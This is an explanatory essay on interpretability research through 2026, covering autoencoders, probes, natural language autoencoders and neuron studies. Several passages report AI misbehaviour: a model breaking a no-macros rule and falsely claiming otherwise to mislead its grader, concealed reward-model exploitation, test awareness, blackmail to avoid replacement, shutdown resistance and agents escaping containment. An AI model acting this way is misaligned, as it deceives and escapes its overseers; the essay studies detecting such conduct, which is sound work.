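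These reasons are about rising demand for short-term work and don't imply that full understanding has become harder. Sina's commentary adds that researchers gradually came to see complete reverse engineering as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible in the short term. That may well be true, but the commentary doesn't attribute this explanation of the change to Lindsey.

Amodei could still win his bet despite the change. Anthropic's team is no longer concentrating on the MRI he wrote of, which would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but the check-up he described only has to find most kinds of problem with high probability. A collection of partial methods might be enough for that, just as doctors can diagnose many diseases without a complete theory of the body.

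By June 2028 it should also be possible to check Lindsey's forecast of 6 to 18 months by seeing whether the research has changed how Anthropic trains, monitors or releases its models.

### The case for carrying on

A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao gave this as a personal opinion and admitted that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

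Gao first argues that deep understanding makes it much easier to find out what is wrong. Programmers can look for a fault by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals only a little and the overall picture may mislead them. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state at each step, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao's second argument is that future AI may be very different from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

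Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour in a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

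Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of. Gao sees this as normal for a young field, which has to start with weaker measures and move on to stronger ones. The team's next big target might be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. That would be a considerable achievement, but GPT-1 is tiny compared with the models people worry about.

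In the most detailed reply to Gao, a critic questioned what "full understanding" could mean. The critic argued that AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no person can hold it all in mind. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. The critic wondered how the ambitious programme differed from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for good but incomplete arguments.

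Another supporter offered a better reason to keep both. Pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal and use it to improve the model, but this can teach the model to hide the signal. Researchers who understood what caused the fault could correct the cause instead. This supporter considered a research programme promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on a practical task, they may discard work that produces understanding but has no immediate use.

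The most optimistic argument of 2026 is that the field misjudged the problem. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too soon. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Now at Goodfire, an interpretability company, he has made a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He believes that much of what looked like superposition was one concept extending to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

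If he is right, researchers have been too pessimistic about how tangled networks are. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

However, Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity one includes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such methods work on models whose designs are secret.

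Even if the figures are correct, they wouldn't rule out hidden problems. In a network with a million neurons, an unexplained 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons' worth of activity. Wiblin raised a similar worry with Nanda, that a model's deception might be in the 1% that nobody understands. A person can also know what every neuron responds to without knowing what the whole network will do.

### Was the problem harder, or the time shorter?

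These changes of plan could mean that researchers found the problem harder than they expected, that they now think they have less time, or that they found better ways to help. If the problem is harder, forecasters should expect full understanding later. If researchers only think they have less time, that forecast shouldn't change, because a project that needs fifteen years still needs fifteen years when people decide they have only five. Better tools might bring useful detectors sooner without changing the date of full understanding.

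Difficulty clearly played a part at DeepMind. The team had tested sparse autoencoders, a popular method, for a year and seen its specific prediction about them fail. This is much stronger evidence of difficulty than a general feeling that the work is slow, but it counts mainly against sparse autoencoders, not every route to full understanding.

A shortage of time better explains much of what happened at Anthropic. The team's new work responds to past incidents and to models that already hide more of their thinking. Other parts of the company are under the same pressure. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may give interpretability researchers more time, but it doesn't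 show how much they need.

Better tools influenced both teams, though the better tools were often the simpler ones. When DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, they read what it had written, guessed that conflicting instructions were the cause, and clarified them. The resistance stopped, so they never needed to look inside the model. Anthropic also has new tools, including one that reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have improved that tool in *Circuits Updates*. Sina reports that Anthropic's AI research agents have begun to locate the parts of a model involved in bad behaviour.

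Two of the leading teams are now putting less effort into full understanding, so it will probably arrive later than it otherwise would have, even if the problem is no harder than people thought in 2023. AI agents could make up for the lost effort if they become good enough at this kind of research. A forecaster who sees slow progress over the next few years will need to check how many people and AI agents were working on the problem before attributing the slow progress to its difficulty.

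## What can interpretability do dependably in December 2026?

Interpretability tools can dependably help people investigate why a model misbehaved, as long as people check the answer another way. Simple probes can also detect a few kinds of content with a measured error rate. No tool can yet show that a large model is free of hidden faults, and researchers have been unable to fully explain even some networks with only a few hundred weights.

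### What sparse autoencoders found

Researchers had the highest hopes for sparse autoencoders, because these seemed able to list a model's concepts without anyone having to guess them in advance. In May 2024 Anthropic trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Some features were remarkably good, such as one that was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and also when the model received a photograph of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

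They also found features for lies, flattery and security flaws in code, but warned against reading too much into them. A model needs a concept of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so an active lying feature doesn't mean that the model is lying to its user.

The list of features had large gaps. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a large sample of text, which left roughly 12 million that were. Claude could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The list could also be missing a feature for an intention to deceive.

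Researchers can measure what an autoencoder leaves out by replacing the model's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's copy and seeing how much worse the model predicts the next word. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this with the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires copies at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

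Most papers reported this damage in a way that made it look small. The standard measure of prediction is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that really comes next. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the loss of a well-planned model falls with the computation *C* used to train it, roughly as follows:

loss = 1.69 + k / C^0.154

Suppose inserting the copy raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.2, an increase of only 10%. But more training can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.69, and that part has grown from 0.31 to 0.51, or by a factor of about 1.65. Raising the loss this much by training the model less would require cutting the compute by a factor of 1.65^(1/0.154), or about 25.

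Leo Gao and Neel Nanda agreed with Bushnaq that researchers should look at the damage this way. But Nanda pointed out that the right curve for a particular model is hard to find, so the exact factor is uncertain. He also guessed that autoencoders could be useful even if their copies were poor.

A good score can also mislead. Researchers have trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and the usual summary scores often couldn't distinguish the results from those for properly trained models. Yet some features of the trained models clearly came from what those models had learned.

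### Simple probes did better

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team changed its plans partly because a prediction about probes failed. The team tested probes on a task that a company might really need done, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. On requests unlike those in the training data, ordinary probes were still nearly perfect, but probes built on a few of an autoencoder's features did noticeably worse. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

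The result makes sense if the autoencoder throws away information that a probe could have used. Similarly, Chris Potts of Stanford points out in *Methodological disaster zone* that autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a Stanford benchmark that tests how well different methods can detect a concept in a model's activity or make the model write about it.

Probes are well suited to detecting harmful requests because people can label the examples, so a team can measure how often a probe is wrong. Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to help stop people misusing it for cyberattacks. But its researchers reported in January 2026 that existing designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long, and they had to develop new designs. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the probe and kind of input tested, and a team has to measure it again when users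 start doing something new.

### Turning activity into sentences

Features and circuits take skill to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves". In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose output anyone can read, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA is a pair of language models that turn a model's internal activity into a text description and back.

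Both members of the pair start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activity at one point in a text, a long list of numbers *h*, in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt. It then writes a few short paragraphs describing *h*. The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers of the model, reads this description without seeing *h* and produces its own list of numbers, *ĥ*. Training tries to make the following quantity small:

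‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers train the reconstructor in the ordinary way, adjusting its weights to bring *ĥ* closer to the known right answer, *h*. The verbaliser needs a different procedure because its output is text and nobody has a correct description to compare it with. It receives a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild *h* more accurately from its description, so it gradually becomes more likely to write descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

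When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they gave both models preliminary training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the two models learned to convert between these guesses and the real activity.

The quality score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activity and 1 if it rebuilds *h* perfectly. Preliminary training brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the description still fails to convey 30% of the variation in the model's activity.

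The training signal doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The two models could have learned to encode information in the choice of words or the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

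The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of Claude's activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activity. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it would hardly have worked if the description had been unrelated to Claude's plan.

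### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks on Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, which seemed a possible cause, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

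Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some of its training examples paired a message translated into English with an answer mistakenly left untranslated, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is interpretability at its best as an aid to investigation, because the researchers got an idea from an interpretability tool that nobody had thought of and then confirmed it without the tool.

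In another case, Claude had to use a calculator program that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how autoencoder features influence one another, supported this account. The descriptions also contained references to deception, but only at the point where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

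The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. The model had instructions to do a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, it was considering how to mislead whoever graded the work, but it did not mention this in anything it wrote.

NLAs also helped with the problem of models that behave well because they suspect a test. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected one, the researchers obtained NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any of the 50 referred to a test. The share of responses counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test. The share mostly changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic, or directly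 strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

The method supports comparisons between tests, but its error rate as a detector is unknown. Among 50 conversations from Anthropic's use of its coding tool, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. That is 4%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. For a company with a million similar conversations a day, that means between 5,000 and 140,000 false alarms a day. The method also missed real cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the method found suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in its written reasoning, because the 50 random points usually fell outside the short passage where Claude discussed it.

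### Finding a planted goal

A more controlled test used a deliberately faulty model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Haiku was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

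AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. They succeeded if they discovered the root cause, which was that the model represented its behavior as exploiting documented errors. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. Autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other oddities.

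Other details make the result less impressive. When the agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they found the documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual oddities the agents found. The researchers had also widened an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favours tools that produce such evidence.

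The choice of layer mattered too. Output from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but output from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who had tried only the later layer could have concluded that the model had no hidden goal.

### Why a readable description may be wrong

The descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which further training doesn't reduce. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced a description with a false reference to a particular royal chronicle, which the text never mentioned. Most errors are like this one, with an invented detail within the correct general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a statement if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

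They can catch this sort of mistake by checking the text, but they have no right answer to compare with a description of what the model was thinking, such as "suspects that this is a test". An error rate for statements about Korean history may not apply to such descriptions.

The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could guess something plausible from a small clue in the activity. It also learned its style from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. A probe is much too simple to make things up like this. A model may also contain information that no verbaliser can put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that somebody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how serious this limit is.

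The tool also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every token it examines, so it has to write about 5 million to cover a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The researchers consider anything much longer impractical, yet long conversations are common in their audits. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* recommends training specialised AI assistants to understand models for us. These assistants could help with the volume of reading, but people would then need a way to check them.

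### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool from 2026, gives a list of words instead of a paragraph. Partway through the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good list would include "Texas".

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry records how much one number late in the network changes when somebody slightly changes one number at an earlier layer. The lens averages these tables over a great many positions in text to get a single table *J* for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activity *h* by *J* estimates how that activity tends to push the end of the network. Another table, *U*, which the model already uses to choose its next word, then turns the result into a score for every word:

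scores = U J h

The readout is the list of words with the highest scores. This method takes far less computation than an NLA, and a fixed multiplication leaves little room for made-up content. But it can show only ideas that correspond to a word in the model's vocabulary, and because it uses an average over many texts, it may work poorly on a particular one.

The average is also sensitive to noise. Suppose one entry in the table is 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 at three positions and −9 at a fourth, where the calculation went wrong. The average is −1.5, but without the fourth position it would be 1.0, so even the sign is wrong. The J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's October revision, deals with this by sorting the activity at each layer into clusters and calculating a separate table for each. It then combines the tables with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor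 readouts. It also removes words that turn up for no good reason.

In their tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. They presented this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The result makes the new lens a better source of leads, but it doesn't establish how often the lens misses a step the model actually took.

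### Risk reports and security incidents

Finding a cause during an audit is different from relying on interpretability to decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic's risk reports, which estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, show how far the company is from relying on it in this way. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for earlier models, and said that it needed to speed up its work on reducing risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report of 14 August covered three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate for the first threat from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

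Interpretability is at most a secondary support for such ratings, since Sina reported that Anthropic has doubts about monitoring internal activity. The monitoring Anthropic described in its February report included informal observation by staff, automatic review of coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. These mostly depend on what a model does, so they would work much the same without interpretability.

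Interpretability didn't give dependable warning of the security incidents of 2026 either. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents escaped containment that summer and caused disruption on the internet, often without the knowledge of the companies that had built them. Either no tool was monitoring the agents' internals for this, or the monitoring failed to warn people in time.

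NLAs would also have been hard to use in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, even if the outside investigators could have run the main model. If each of their roughly 1,300 transcripts had contained just 10,000 tokens, describing every token would have required generating 6.5 billion tokens. An investigator would first have had to decide which moments were suspicious, most likely by reading the transcripts.

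### Are neurons legible after all?

Researchers built all of these tools, except the simple probe, largely because they had concluded that single neurons made no sense. If Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay is right, they gave up on neurons too early, and many of the gaps in the autoencoders' lists come from an unnecessary change of approach.

His main evidence is an old image recogniser, InceptionV1, which contained a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape found in both. When he and Chris Olah studied the network years ago, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata has since retrained it with modern improvements to its design, but the same size and training pictures. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

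He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence about that network, but it may not carry over to language models, which have to represent a much wider range of things.

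*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each piece of text raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

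These results are much better than what researchers had in 2023, but weaker than they sound. If a loss of 2.0 rises by 2.9%, the formula given earlier implies that the model performs only as well as one trained with about a third of the computation. Rare cases are also a problem, as they are for a deception detector. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, an error rate of 5% means about 50 false alarms for each real case.

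*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest because it has so many more neurons. Someone trying to follow what a model is doing has to deal with that number, so the smaller share helps little.

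Some of the best independent support for Cammarata comes from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 helps to produce the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. The neuron looks incoherent if you read only the texts that activate it, but its role is quite simple once you see which word it adds. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

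*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is similar to what happened with autoencoders. Neurons also helped auditors find behaviour that somebody had trained into a model, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

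Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose job somebody can describe, while Hilton is estimating how much of the model's behaviour anybody can explain.

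Researchers at Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI models, made a related objection, that neuron-level accounts did not explain complex behaviour. Two years earlier, the laboratory had published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which described every neuron in a version of Llama 3.1. The descriptions were similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures, but the one for the "John" neuron did not mention John.

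According to testingthewaters, the founders of interpretability hoped to anticipate problems before they appeared. But agents write a neuron's description from a sample of texts that activate it today, so the description may leave out what the neuron does in situations outside that sample.

### A network with 432 weights

Even for a very small network, a description of the parts can fall far short of explaining the whole. In early 2026 the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. One of them takes in ten numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second largest. It has 432 weights: 16 to take in each number, 16 × 16 = 256 to update its memory of 16 values, and 16 × 10 = 160 to choose among the ten positions.

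A programmer could write a perfect program for this task in a few minutes. The network is right most of the time, but when the Center released the collection, it could not fully explain how the network does this. By the Center's demanding standard, a full explanation should let a person work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on many examples. Researchers could explain smaller versions and understood parts of this one.

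For most safety purposes, this standard is far stricter than necessary. But proving that a fault is absent requires something close to it, and the leading models have billions of times as many weights as this small network. Some parts of a large model may be easier to understand than a tiny network's crowded memory, so the difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. Even so, we shouldn't expect a proof about a whole leading model while a network of 432 weights is still this hard to understand.

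### Which tool can people rely on for which job?

For most tasks, the evidence supports only the lowest of the four levels.

| Task | Most useful tools | Level of reliance supported |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting why a model behaved oddly | NLAs, autoencoder features, Jacobian lens | Aid to investigation |
| Finding a goal or behaviour that somebody planted | NLAs, neurons | Aid to investigation |
| Detecting content that people can label, such as harmful requests | Probes | Detector with a known error rate, for inputs like those tested |
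| Comparing how often a model suspects a test | NLAs | Aid to investigation |
| Detecting deception | Probes, NLAs | Aid to investigation, because nobody knows the error rate |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Several tools alongside tests of behaviour | Minor evidence in a safety argument |
| Showing that a large model has no hidden fault | None | None |

The entry for release decisions applies mainly to evidence of a problem, such as the sign that Mythos Preview was trying to mislead its grader. If the NLAs had found no such sign, it might have been because they were reading the wrong layer or the wrong 50 words.

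## Does the history carry over to interpretability?

The history applies most to attempts to fully understand a model, and least to using interpretability to find leads. Someone trying to explain everything a model does is much like Papert in 1966, who had encouraging results on easy cases and no way to tell how much work was left. But interpretability researchers can do experiments that nobody could do on human vision or language, and they now have AI agents to help.

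### What looks familiar

The best-known circuits come from small models and from behaviours that are easy to isolate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) uses six published circuit analyses as test cases. Five are of models with at most a few hundred million weights, and the sixth is of a model with seven billion. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This behaviour is easy to isolate because there is one right answer, a single word, and researchers can make thousands of similar sentences by changing the names.

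Interpretability research has built on simple sentences like this one. Knowing how a model picks "Mary" helps little in understanding how it decides whether to mention a mistake in its own work. That decision has no fixed answer and may take thousands of words of reasoning. Researchers have since traced circuits in commercial models, as in the Dallas example, but still for one short prompt at a time.

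An explanation can also fail outside the examples it came from. Earlier researchers described one component of a small model as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how much of a model remains unexplained, so Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right. Lenat, by contrast, could count his rules and see that his first estimate had been too low.

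The models also keep changing while researchers study them, whereas cups and the English language stayed much the same. In *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, Betley doubts that the most advanced AI will be a simple transformer. If it isn't, today's methods may stop working when there is little time to develop new ones. One reply was that transformers had changed little in seven years and that companies had invested heavily in them, including a startup that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip that can run nothing else. This is a good reason to expect the basic design to last, but models can become harder to study even if it does, for example by doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

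Safety depends on rare cases, as self-driving does, and a model may conceal those cases. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, so they can't rely on its behaviour. That is a reason to look inside the model, but retraining it whenever a tool finds a warning sign can teach it to hide the sign. The objects a vision system recognises don't change in response to better detectors, so in this respect interpretability could turn out harder than vision or translation.

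### A worm with 302 neurons

Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network, alter any of them, and repeat an experiment as often as they like with nothing else changed, which Papert could not do with human vision. We can judge how much this access helps by looking at other systems that scientists have been able to observe almost completely. These are a closer comparison than vision or translation, because the goal was to explain something that already worked.

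In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has only 302 neurons, and they are so similar from one worm to the next that biologists have named each one. The diagram was nearly complete, but Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that a major gap had remained in the nerve cord along the worm's underside. They thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

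Knowing the wiring wasn't sufficient. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring.

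Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest. But its overall R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Biologists had published the wiring it was based on thirty-seven years earlier.

The wiring diagram predicted the responses badly partly because it lacks information. It shows where neurons connect, but often not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their own measurements, the predictions improved but remained poor. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without following the wiring. In mutant worms that lack one of the main forms of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses better, though still badly.

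A neural network has neither problem. Its weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and no signal travels outside those connections. Anyone with the weights can run the network and reproduce what it does, which nobody can yet do for the worm. The worm is mainly a case of incomplete data, so it is only weak evidence about what happens when the data are complete.

Biologists have still learned a lot about parts of the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists discoveries from experiments with light, including neurons that control the rhythm of its movement and single neurons that affect several behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. But forty years after the wiring diagram, *Synchronization properties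 in C. elegans* (2026) still described how wiring gives rise to function in general as "a central question in biology".

### The Donkey Kong transistors

Standard methods from neuroscience failed to explain a microprocessor even when no data was missing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied them to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed it accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games, so Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They also knew the right answer, because people had designed the chip and engineering students learn how such chips work.

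In one experiment, the researchers jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether three games would still start. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 carry out simple operations, such as adding, that only one of the games needed while starting up. Someone studying the chip as they would a brain might wrongly conclude that some of them were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

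Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Jonas and Kording found that the activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for finding how parts of the chip influence one another identified some connections correctly but missed others. None of the methods showed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is how a student would describe it.

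Interpretability researchers could easily make a mistake like concluding that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose that switching off a feature stops a model from lying in every test a team tries. The feature might represent deception, or it might represent something more general that those lies depended on, such as keeping track of what another person believes. In that case, it would also be active in many honest conversations, and the model might still tell other kinds of lies with it switched off.

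The likeness to interpretability fails in several places, and not all of them favour the same side:

| | Worm | Chip | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 302 neurons | 3,510 transistors | Billions of weights |
| Strengths and signs of connections known | Only partly | Yes | Yes |
| Same experiment gives the same result | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers could choose what it worked on | Partly | Only among three games | Yes |
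| Somebody already knows how it works | No | Yes | No |

Being able to choose the input is a large advantage. Jonas and Kording thought their experiment with the jammed transistors would have been far more meaningful if they had been able to control exactly what code the chip was running. Researchers who study language models have that control, and they used it when they replaced Dallas with Oakland and kept the rest of the sentence the same. The chip study also tested only the routine use of common methods, not whether a determined team could work out the chip. Jonas and Kording thought neuroscientists could do so with better approaches.

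On the other hand, the chip is much smaller and tidier than a language model, and people know what parts to expect in it. Jonas and Kording wrote that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Nobody knows what parts to look for in a language model. MIRI argues that a model's concepts are probably so alien that they wouldn't translate well into human thinking, even if people could find them among the model's numbers. Features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are only weak evidence against this, because researchers can recognise only the features that match ideas they already have.

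The closest case may be the network with 432 weights. Researchers can read, change and rerun it freely, and they still can't fully explain it. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but in all three, researchers still had most of the work to do after they got access to the parts.

### What is 81% worth?

A partial understanding of a model can still be useful. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they combine interpretability with other methods. Taken literally, this means an 81% chance of noticing a given concept at a given moment. If a second method caught 70% of the cases the first one missed, the two together would miss about 6% (0.19 × 0.3). This depends on the two methods failing for different reasons, and a model that had learned to hide something from one might well have hidden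 it from both.

Some useful partial results take very little understanding. To find Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, researchers took the difference between its activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" and its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* calls such methods "incredibly stupid", though not as a criticism. Machine vision was also useful in factories long before it could recognise a cup on a cluttered desk. The history is therefore compatible with interpretability being useful soon, but it gives reason to doubt that interpretability will quickly go from being useful in one setting to being dependable in all of them.

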